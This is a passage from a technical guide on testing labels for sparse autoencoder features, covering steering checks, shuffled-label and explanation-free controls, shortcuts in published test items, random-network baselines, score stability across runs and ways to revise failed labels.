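| High-activating images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activating images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On the bird and car images, adding low-activating examples raises accuracy by about six points or more, and then adding reconstructions raises it by another one or two. The gain from reconstructions is probably real, since it appears in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but low-activating examples are the better first addition. The text labels did worst on the birds and cars, so a sentence leaves out much of what those images show about a feature.

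Gu and colleagues also fed the altered pictures back into the encoder to check whether the feature's activation had changed in the intended direction. It had in only 64.4% of cases for single-patch features, and in 87.0% for features of the token that summarises the whole image, which they steered through several patch features at once. In the remaining cases, a picture may show a real change that has little to do with the feature. Testers of language models can run the same check by feeding the steered text back into the unmodified model and seeing whether the feature fires, though a pure output feature might not.

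### Misleading passes and failures

Strong steering can seem to confirm that a feature represents a concept even if the feature only promotes one word. If the model writes "reputation reputation reputation", a judge asked only about the concept will give full marks. Lower strengths help to distinguish the two cases, because a feature that represents reputation should also produce sentences about someone's good name or standing, while one that only promotes the word will either produce that word or have no effect.

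In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for SAE features, three agents found a feature that made the model answer in fluent Portuguese across six different kinds of request. Another agent's feature for clinical symptoms made the model respond to a request for a two-sentence self-introduction with a rambling medical history. The harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores would be near zero for this response, because the model ignored the instruction. But the response did contain the labelled concept, so it supports the label even though it is a reason not to use the feature. A test of labels should therefore report the three scores separately.

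A good label can also fail the test because steering too strongly may make the text so incoherent that no judge can recognise the concept in it. Running the test at several strengths shows whether the concept appears before the text breaks down. The wording of the label also affects the result. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* uses a judge to grade steered text from 0 to 3 for the labelled concept, and notes that an SAE with more specific labels may score lower because the output is related to the label but doesn't match it exactly.

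A prompt can elicit the labelled concept without any steering. After "The company is known for its", a model might write about reputation anyway, and a judge who sees only the steered text will attribute this to the feature. The intervention score corrects for this by subtracting the result for the unsteered text. But if the unsteered text is already about reputation on most prompts, steering can add little, and the score will be low even for a correct label. Paulo and colleagues' method is susceptible to this problem because it draws prompts from texts on which the feature already fires. Neutral prompts avoid the problem when the tester amplifies the feature, but ablation requires prompts that elicit the concept, because otherwise there is nothing to remove.

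Ablating a feature may have no effect because other features supply the same information. The "starts with S" feature studied by Chanin and colleagues does not activate on "short", where another feature carries the first letter. Ablating "starts with S" there would change nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. Amplifying one feature of a group can also understate the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering when similar features are combined, and Arad and colleagues list interactions between features as an open problem. When changing a feature has no effect, it is worth repeating the test on the feature and its nearest neighbours together, with a random group of the same size as a control. If only the group of neighbours produces the labelled effect, the label may fit that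 group better than it fits any single feature in it.

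## Checking that the score measures the label

A label can score well for reasons unrelated to the label. The way the tester cut or marked the texts may reveal the answers, or the scorer may rely on which tokens tend to activate features in general. The score may also be high by chance on one sample of texts. To check for these problems, a tester can score a label from the wrong feature, score a rule that doesn't use the label, run the whole procedure on an untrained network, and repeat the test on fresh samples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes sanity checks in a general framework for such scores.

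### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to give each feature another feature's label and score that label with the same scorer on the same texts. If the score depends on the label, it should fall to chance. Chen ran this control with the commercial model Jev. Jev's balanced accuracy in detection fell from 0.803 to 0.504 on 50 SAE features, and its simulation score fell from 0.197 to 0.017 on 400 of OpenAI's neurons.

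Most shuffled labels are about an unrelated subject, so a scorer that recognises only the general subject of a text will pass this control. Taking the wrong label from a feature with a similar decoder direction makes the control harder to pass. If the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" scored 0.85 on its own feature and "Alcatraz" scored 0.80 on the same feature, most of the score would come from recognising texts about San Francisco.

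Even with a hard shuffled label, the control can look perfect while the score barely measures how accurate the label is. For example, a scorer might first check whether the label roughly suits the texts and, if it does, answer according to where the marks are. This scorer rejects every text when given a shuffled label and gets 0.5, but it gets nearly everything right with any roughly suitable label, provided that the marks give away the answers.

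Chen found a real case of this gap by training a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature. The encoder learned from the stored examples of 360 features on Neuronpedia and then made predictions for 100 others.

| Encoder | Mean correlation with the true activations |
|---|---|
| Trained with labels, given the right label | 0.526 |
| Trained with labels, given a shuffled label | about 0.16 |
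| Trained without any labels | 0.438 |

Shuffling the labels cut the score by more than two-thirds, yet an encoder that was never given labels reached 83% of the full score. The results differ because an encoder that has learned to rely on labels does worse with wrong ones than if it had ignored them. The shuffled control therefore shows that the scorer uses the label, but not how much of the score was available without it.

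### Scoring a rule that never reads the label

An explanation-free rule shows what score can be reached without the label. Chen defines it as a rule that may use token positions, the marks, and which text a token belongs to, but not the label or the words. A score is evidence about the label only if it beats the best such rule's score on the same items and falls to that rule's level or below when the label is shuffled. The tester should choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules picked afterwards will look good partly by luck.

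The main test used fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B did nearly all of the 1,001 runs. Each run had 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia had cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the ninth token, which is the centre. One rule therefore accepts a text if its centre token is marked and rejects it otherwise. Another rule uses only the number of marks.

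| Who answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule: is the centre token marked? | 0.979 |
| Rule: how many marks are there? | 0.969 |
| All stored scorers | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 |

These figures depend on a reconstruction, because Neuronpedia stored the texts, the activations and the scorers' answers, but not which tokens had been marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the code that Neuronpedia appears to have used, and had to infer which version. In activating texts, this code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the text's maximum. In silent texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens at positions chosen with a fixed random seed.

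A wrong guess about the seed would change only the positions of the marks in silent texts. Chen therefore also calculated the result for random positions, and the centre rule's accuracy dropped to 0.880. This drop is about what we would expect, since silent texts have 3.6 marks on average and random placement would put a mark in the centre of about a fifth of them. The rule's mean accuracy is still higher than the scorers', but it beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. A wrong guess would not affect the rule that counts marks, so that rule is the safer evidence.

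A rule that gets 0.979 shows that the items could be answered without the label, so a score of 0.838 doesn't prove that the label is good. It doesn't show that Gemini or Llama used the same shortcut, and they may still have judged the labels as intended.

### Position, marks and order

The shortcuts in public pipelines come from ordinary decisions about how to build test items, and removing one can leave another in place.

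| Source of the items | What gives away the answer | Rule's score | Scorers on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Activation peaks in the centre of the text | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | Silent texts have more marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's program delphi | Silent texts always have a mark in the same place | 0.978 | No stored scores |
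| OpenAI's simulation files | The five strongest texts come first | 0.227 (correlation) | 0.160 (correlation) |

Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But silent texts have 19.9 marks on average, while activating texts have 9.2. This is because the code sets the number of marks in a silent text by counting all the active tokens in the activating texts, but marks only the stronger active tokens in the activating texts.

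By default, delphi doesn't centre the texts either. It always marks position 24 of 32 in a silent text, whereas only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. The setting that controls centring is inverted, so "True" turns it off. With centring on, the rule based on position 24 fails, but a second mark at position 31 reveals 99.4% of the answers. Chen found this second rule only after looking at the data.

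Chen also noticed that delphi uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test examples. As a result, the explainer has already seen ten of the 50 activating test texts for every feature. Neither a shuffled label nor a rule based on marks would reveal this overlap, so it needs a separate check.

Detection gives these rules no marks to use, even when the texts are cut around the peak, as they are in the benchmark SAEBench.

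For OpenAI's neurons, the rule predicts an activation of 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on the rest. It scored higher than GPT-4's simulations for 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. The result shows how much of a simulation score can come from telling texts with strong activations from texts with weak ones, without identifying which tokens are active.

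### How much the marks can give away

A short formula limits the balanced accuracy of any rule that reads only the marks. Let q₊ be the share of activating texts that the rule accepts and q₋ the share of silent texts that it accepts. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + q₊ − q₋)

The difference q₊ − q₋ can't exceed the total variation distance, or TV, between the marks in the two groups. TV is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any set of mark patterns. It is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in both groups and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. Therefore

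balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

and the best possible rule, which accepts every pattern that is more common in activating texts, reaches this limit.

Suppose a rule looks only at position 24 in delphi's default setting. All silent texts and 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there, so TV is 1 − 0.043 = 0.957 and the limit is ½ × 1.957 = 0.978. A rule that accepts texts with no mark at position 24 reaches this limit exactly. A tester can calculate the limit for a new set of items before a scorer judges them.

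### Splitting a simulation score

Simulation uses no marks, but it computes one correlation over the tokens of all the texts, so a scorer can get a positive score just by telling which texts activate the feature. Suppose there are two texts of four tokens each, and the feature fires once in the first, with strength 8, and never in the second. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.38, although its predictions don't distinguish the token where the feature fired from the other three in that text.

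Chen splits the score r into a part within texts and a part between them:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

- η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the means of the texts.
- η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations.
- r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's mean from its tokens.
- r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted means of the texts, weighted by length.

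In the example, variation between texts contributes 8 of the total sum of squares of 56, so η² = 0.14 and η = 0.38. A prediction that is constant within each text has η̂ = 1, so the within-text part is zero and the score can't exceed η.

For the 400 OpenAI neurons, η is 0.288 on average, so predicting each text's mean activation for every token in it would score higher than both GPT-4 (0.160) and Jev (0.197). Of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4, 0.027 comes from predicting differences between texts and 0.010 from predicting where activations fall within them. The lead disappears with a rank correlation, where GPT-4 scores 0.083 and Jev 0.074. Jev may also have been trained on these data, since OpenAI published them in 2023 and Jev's makers don't disclose its training data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Jev is better at finding the tokens that a label describes.

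### Natural windows

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For each of 49 features of the GPT-2 SAE, Chen usually used five 64-token windows containing an activation, with the peak at a random position, and five windows drawn at random. The table compares simulation scores on these windows with scores on the stored examples for the same features.

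| Prediction | Stored examples | Natural windows |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 on the centre token, 0 elsewhere | 0.720 | 0.003 |
| Jev, true label | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled label | not given | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true label | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled label | not given | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features, chosen afterwards | not given | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | not given | 0.171 |
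| True mean activation of each text | not given | 0.166 |

Always guessing the centre beats both models by a wide margin on the stored examples but is worthless on the natural windows, where Jev's score depends almost entirely on having the right label. Jev also beats the predictions that use the true activations to choose a position or set each text's level. About 0.285 of its 0.331 score comes from predicting where activations fall within texts. Llama clearly uses the label too, but it does no better than always guessing the best position for each feature. That comparison is demanding because the position was chosen using the true activations.

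The peak in such windows should be placed at random over the whole window. Chen first drew each position from the range that the surrounding text allowed, which pushed the peaks towards the ends, and had to discard that set. Each text must also start with the model's special token. Without it, activations recomputed on the stored examples had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.978 with it. GPT-2 produces a huge activation vector at whatever token comes first, and the SAE then assigned most of its activation to that token.

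Joining examples into longer passages doesn't help. Chen tried passages made of four stored examples, and the peaks moved to the centres of the four pieces. Guessing those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

### Whether the cues change the conclusions

Inflated scores would do less damage if they kept features in the same order. Chen tested whether they did, using Jev's simulation scores, and decided beforehand to count the inflation as harmful if the scores on stored examples followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on natural windows, by more than chance could explain.

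Instead, the rank correlation was higher with the natural windows (0.732) than with the centre rule (0.512). Jev's mean score was lower on natural windows for 44 of the 49 features, so the level of the scores changed more clearly than their order. Some of that drop may be because the natural windows are longer and include more random text.

This test could easily miss moderate harm. When Chen applied the same criterion to artificial scores that mixed the position cue with the natural-window scores, it detected no harm until the cue's weight reached 0.6. A related test compared several labels for the same feature to find which scored best. The same label scored best on both sets of texts for 36 of 49 features. Random halves of a single set disagreed about as often as the two sets did, so ten windows per feature are too few to choose between labels, with or without a cue.

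There is also little direct evidence on whether scorers use the cues in fuzzing. For the first 50 features, the centre rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 of each scorer's items. The scorers mostly went against the rule on these, accepting nine or ten of the 11 activating texts without a central mark and rejecting all five silent texts with one. But their accuracy was higher on features where counting marks worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number of marks, or both counting and judging may be easier when a feature fires sharply. The published rankings have therefore not been refuted, but their absolute scores are weak evidence about the labels.

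### Repairing the test items

Each shortcut has its own repair, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Position.** Cut the texts so that the activation peak can fall anywhere, and include the start token. Chen built these texts and confirmed that the centre rule fails on them.
- **Marks.** Give each silent text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. TV is then zero in expectation, and a rule that reads only marks gets 0.5. Chen derived this repair but didn't build or score any such items.
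- **Order and level.** Report the within-text part of a simulation score beside the pooled score. This separates the cue without removing it.
- **Overlap.** Keep the explainer's examples out of the test. In delphi, this requires different random draws for the two.

Matching the positions of the marks could conflict with the hard negatives that fuzzing needs. In "the bus stop", the mark has to be on "stop", which may not be at the same position as the mark in the activating text. If the activating text has its mark on token 20, the tester can cut the silent text so that "stop" is also token 20. The mark positions then follow the same distribution in both groups, and the scorer still has to decide whether "stop" fits the label.

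Explanation-free rules can't detect every shortcut. A scorer might reject every text where a comma or full stop is marked, because these rarely activate features. Chen's rules don't use the words, so they would miss this. A shuffled label should expose the shortcut if the scorer makes the same judgment whatever the label. Testing a scorer with only the text and the marks would give a better idea of how well it can do without a label.

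### A network that has learned nothing

Even if a score measures the label accurately, researchers may conclude too much from it. They often treat a high average score for an SAE as evidence that it has found concepts the network learned in training. If that inference is sound, an SAE trained on a random network should score much lower. The comparison of BERT's neurons with random directions, described earlier, is a small version of this control.

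Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of five versions of each network:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully re-randomised | Random numbers replaced all the weights, with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix |
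| Re-randomised except for the embeddings | The same, but each token kept its trained vector |
| At initialisation | The weights were those from before training started |
| Noise control | The weights were trained, but every occurrence of a token received a new random vector |

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used a one-layer model, found that automated scores separated trained weights from random ones.

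The noise control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give everything a high score. Unlike the noise control, the random networks have a consistent link between a token and its vector. If "stop" always enters a random network as the same vector, the network will turn it into much the same activations each time, and an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "stop".

The features of the random networks did tend to be of this kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

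H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy alone can't identify abstract features, however, because it was also high in the noise control, where the features had no pattern at all.

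### What a high score for a random network shows

A feature in a random network can have a perfectly accurate label. If the feature fires on the word "stop" and nothing else, the label "the word 'stop'" deserves a high score, because the score measures how well the label predicts the activations. But a high score doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues make a related argument in defence of SAEs. A random network still computes something, even if it only preserves or strengthens sparse structure already present in the text, and an SAE may describe this simple computation faithfully. They use toy models to show that this explanation is plausible, but leave open which mechanism is responsible. They also say that some features of trained networks clearly come from learned computation, but they object to treating an average score as proof of it.

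The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that words and concepts are rare in text, so sparsity tends to pick out something meaningful even before training. Useful ideas in chess, they suggest, aren't necessarily rare, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

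For validating a single label, the random network therefore matters only if the label is meant to describe something the model learned. In that case, an easy extra check is to score a label that only lists the tokens on which the feature fires most. If "the tokens 'stop' and 'stops'" scores as well as "urging someone to continue", the activations give no reason to prefer the more abstract label. Testing with hard negatives would make the comparison stricter.

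### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and keep part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted types.

| Type | What stays random | What training can change |
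|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions | When each feature fires |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | When each feature fires, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern to which each feature responds | The activation threshold and the directions |

They trained the SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored 200 features of each type. GPT-4o mini labeled each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating texts, then used the label to judge 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that didn't activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

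On label scores, only the soft-frozen decoder matches fully trained SAEs, although Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines in general as matching them. An activation label describes when a feature fires, and training was free to adjust that in the soft-frozen decoder, so this baseline is far from random for such labels. The frozen encoder is the fairer control. Most of its features scored well below the average for ordinary SAEs, but 30% still had fairly good labels, which shows how easily patterns turn up in language.

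Even the soft-frozen directions have more freedom than the name suggests. If w is the starting direction and v any direction at right angles to it, the limit allows

d = 0.8·w + 0.6·v

which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training can therefore pull each direction a long way towards something useful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of containing a given true feature, but the calculation covers exact matches, not partial ones like this. Tightening the limit to 0.95 had little effect on two other measures of SAE quality, so freedom of this kind probably isn't the whole explanation. They didn't report label scores for the tighter limits.

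The comparison of label scores comes from a single training run. Korznikov and colleagues repeated three other measures with three random seeds, and the ordinary SAEs were often significantly better. They did better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on picking out concepts with a single feature, and 20 of 30 on editing facts. The gaps on the last two measures can be small, but "match" is too strong for the overall results.

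The paper calls its findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". For new SAE designs, it recommends training all three restricted types on the same data, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. It would also be worth repeating the label test with hard negatives, because both this study and the one on random networks used tests that simple labels can pass. We don't know whether a stricter test would separate learned features from random ones.

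### Whether a second run gives the same score

A score can pass all of these controls and still change when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and the open model Apertus-8B. They scored labels with simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity score, which measures whether strong activations contain the labelled concept. They varied one part of the procedure at a time: four corpora, five random draws of examples, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini), and three rewordings of each label. They always used Gemini Flash as the scorer and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment.

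Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features measures how much some features score above others however the test is run. The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every run, and 0 means knowing the feature doesn't help predict its score. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good.

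| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus. (A true share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate can fall slightly below zero when the share is close to zero.)

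Changing the wording hardly affects simulation or detection scores, and detection scores also stay consistent when a different model writes the label. Changing the examples has a much larger effect. For simulation, a feature's score on one draw of examples is practically useless for predicting its score on the next. Changing the corpus also has a large effect, but that may reflect a real difference between the texts, since a feature that responds to source code may correctly score differently on Wikipedia. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, two general collections of text that also gave inconsistent results.

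The study doesn't show how much the score of one fixed label would change on fresh texts. Every new draw also produced a new label, so the figures combine variation from writing the label with variation from testing it. The simulation prompt printed in the paper asks for one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for each token, so its simulation results may not apply to the usual method. A low ICC can also mean that the features are alike. If every feature had a true fuzzing score near 0.7, even a precise test would have a low ICC because the true scores would differ so little.

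The tests were also small. Detection used ten activating texts and ten silent ones, so a scorer with a true accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. If K independent runs are averaged, the expected reliability is

K · ICC / (1 + (K − 1) · ICC)

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18. Averaging ten runs would raise this to about 0.69, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. On Apertus, where the ICC is 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take 40 runs. Using ten times as many texts in a single run would help as much as averaging ten runs if the small sample were the only source of instability, but would help less if much of the instability came from the labels. For simulation, the ICC is about zero, so the formula predicts no quick improvement from adding runs.

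### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average score can stay almost constant while the ranking of the features changes. If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one draw and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times, but someone who picks the highest-scoring feature will pick a different one. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora, even though the ICC was only 0.15.

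They measured the effect on rankings by comparing the k highest-scoring features from two runs, A and B. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They then divided J by the value expected for two random lists of k features drawn from N, which is about k / (2N − k), and called the ratio the lift. For lists of ten features drawn from 250, the expected value is 10/490, or about 0.02. If two such lists share five features, J is 5/15 and the lift is about 16.

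Lift reached about 43 for simulation and detection when only the wording of the labels changed, but it was near or below 1 for simulation, detection and purity when the draw changed. The ten best features from one draw therefore overlapped with the ten best from another no more than random lists would. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses scores to choose features for steering or close inspection.

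Labels from different runs usually had similar meanings according to two automatic measures, even when their scores differed widely. Checking that a second explainer writes roughly the same label therefore doesn't replace scoring it again.

Comparisons between SAEs have the same weakness. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% and the corpus for 50%. These estimates are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination, and the study tried only three types of SAE. But a small difference between two SAEs, each tested on one draw from one corpus, could easily disappear on a second draw.

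### A stability check and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues turn these measures into a check to run before interpreting any scores:

1. Choose one factor to vary, by default the random draw, which is the cheapest to repeat.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Calculate the ICC. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
4. Calculate the lift for the highest-scoring features. A value below 2 means that the selection is close to random.

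Passing is a minimum condition, as they say, and the threshold for lift is very lenient. With ten features chosen from 250, a lift of 2 corresponds to an average overlap of about 0.8 features. Two lists of ten could share only one feature and still pass. Someone who needs to choose particular features should look at the overlap itself and set a higher threshold.

The published experiment combines the uncertainty of the score with the variation between labels. A tester validating a single label should separate the two by keeping the label fixed and redrawing only the test texts.

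The same study proposes a minimum list of details to report, given in the first five rows below. The last four rows add the scorer, which the study kept constant, and the controls discussed above.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the tester selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one |
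| Explainer | Model and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift, or both |
| Scorer | Model, version and prompt |
| Silent texts | Random or hard negatives, and how the tester placed any marks |
| Shuffled label | Its score on the same items |
| Explanation-free rule | The best rule's score on the same items, and whether the tester chose the rule in advance |

A complete result for one label, with invented figures, might then read, "balanced accuracy 0.82 over five draws (range 0.78 to 0.85), shuffled label 0.51, best explanation-free rule 0.54". A reader can see that the score depends on the label, that the items don't give away the answers, and that another label scoring 0.84 would not be clearly better.

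## What to do with a label that fails

When a label fails, the problem may be its wording, the feature or the test. A single low score isn't enough to identify which, but the pattern across several checks often is. In the last two rows below, examples "belong together" if the feature has a high intruder score.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good on strong activations, poor on weak ones | The explainer saw only the strongest texts, or the weak activations are noise | Read the weakest texts. Widen the label if they share something, or restrict it to activations above a cut-off |
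| Specific but not sensitive | The label is too broad, or other features have absorbed some cases | Read the texts that contain the concept but leave the feature silent. Add the missing condition or list the exceptions |
| Sensitive but not specific | The label is too narrow, or the feature has several meanings | Read the activating texts that don't fit. Widen the label or list several concepts |
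| Poor prediction of activity, clear steering effect | The feature reflects what the model is about to write | Describe the output and test that description by steering |
| Good prediction of activity, no steering effect | The steering was too weak, or other features supply the same information | Try several strengths, then steer similar features together. If nothing changes, keep the label but claim no effect |
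| Every label fails, but the examples belong together | The explainer missed the pattern, or the scorer can't apply the label | Write a label by hand and have people apply it |
| Every label fails, and the examples don't belong together | The feature has no single pattern, or the excerpts are too short to show it | Use longer excerpts and look for clusters. If that doesn't help, leave the feature unlabelled |

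In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels that EleutherAI's program delphi had produced for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, to find out which failures are common. They judged 19 of the 50 (38%) to have failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input of features that are better explained by their output. Two were wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". The other three were too long or unclear. One of these used 89 words to list days and times, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. Because the researchers used their own criteria, which include readability, the 38% is not simply an error rate.

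### Failures of the SAE and failures of the explainer

A new label helps only if the feature has a pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for deciding whether it does. The user first compares features with similar decoder directions to see whether they split one concept arbitrarily. For each remaining feature, the user reviews 20 texts from four activation quantiles, three labels from different models, and each label's detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. If the labels are inadequate, the user decides what went wrong.

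Three researchers experienced with SAEs each used the tool on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. They sorted some by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest.

| Category | Source of the failure | Features per researcher | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 7,319–8,403 | Keep the label |
| Missed syntax | Explainer | 70–1,187 | Ask for a new label that covers word forms |
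| Missed context | Explainer | 243–731 | Ask for a new label that covers topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | SAE | 7,123–7,613 | Retrain the SAE or set the feature aside |
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | 18–57 | Retrain the SAE |

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". Each label looked accurate alone, and only comparing the two features showed that the first had an arbitrary exception for "state", much like the absorbed cases described earlier.

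Kim and colleagues tested the diagnoses on the 233 features that at least one researcher had sorted by hand into a final category. One author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, decided the reference answers. They scored the diagnoses by macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Sorting by score thresholds alone reached 0.36. The researchers' hand-made choices reached 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's choices reached only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining the three researchers' diagnoses gave 0.62, but that figure doesn't measure the classifier's performance because every feature in the reference set had at least one hand-made label.

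The classifier wasn't tested on the judgments used to train it, though the reference answers came from the same evidence on the same screen. The results support reading the examples rather than relying on scores, because the score thresholds put 58% of the noisy features in the "well explained" category. However, the results aren't grounds for trusting the diagnosis of a feature whose examples nobody has read.

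Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE and that better prompts for the explainer wouldn't fix them. The choices made by hand support this, with 61 for noisy activation and 20 for the two explainer categories. But DECODE has no category for features with several meanings or features best described by their output. Either kind can look like noise in a list of activating texts, and Kim and colleagues accept that both may need their own category. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, seven of 50 features were of the output kind. A list of concepts and a steering test are worth trying before blaming the SAE. DECODE only diagnoses failures and doesn't revise any labels.

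### Changing the label

A narrower label needs testing as much as the broad one it replaces, because it can be just as wrong. *SAEExplainer* follows one feature through three versions of its label. The first was "HTML tags and their attributes", and the second specified the opening tag for a table footnote. Texts written from these two labels never activated the feature. The third named the tags for superscript, and every text written from it activated the feature.

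Hard negatives, texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, show which condition is missing from a label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) searches for such sentences and uses a branching search to refine labels made of separate components. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write counterexamples for features that seemed to represent reasoning. These are texts without reasoning that activate a feature and texts with reasoning that don't. The study found no genuine reasoning features. Some of the features may respond only to cues that often accompany reasoning, in which case their labels should name the cues.

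Widening a label's wording can lower its detection score. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'". A human expert in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study found that the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and wrote a new label that specified the active word in each phrase. The score fell from 97.5% to 59%.

The wider label is probably more accurate than its lower score suggests. If half the test texts activate the feature, a score of 97.5% means the scorer accepted at least 95% of those texts as containing "so far". The wider label covers the same phrase, so the scorer should have accepted them again. Random texts that don't activate the feature seldom contain "thus far" or "to date", so false alarms are unlikely to explain the drop. Most likely, the scorer couldn't apply the longer label. A tester could use "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" for detection and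 add the active token only for fuzzing.

A label that fails can be restricted to strong activations, as in the label suggested earlier, "Arabic script, when the activation is above 5". The restricted label should come with the number of activations that fall below the cut-off.

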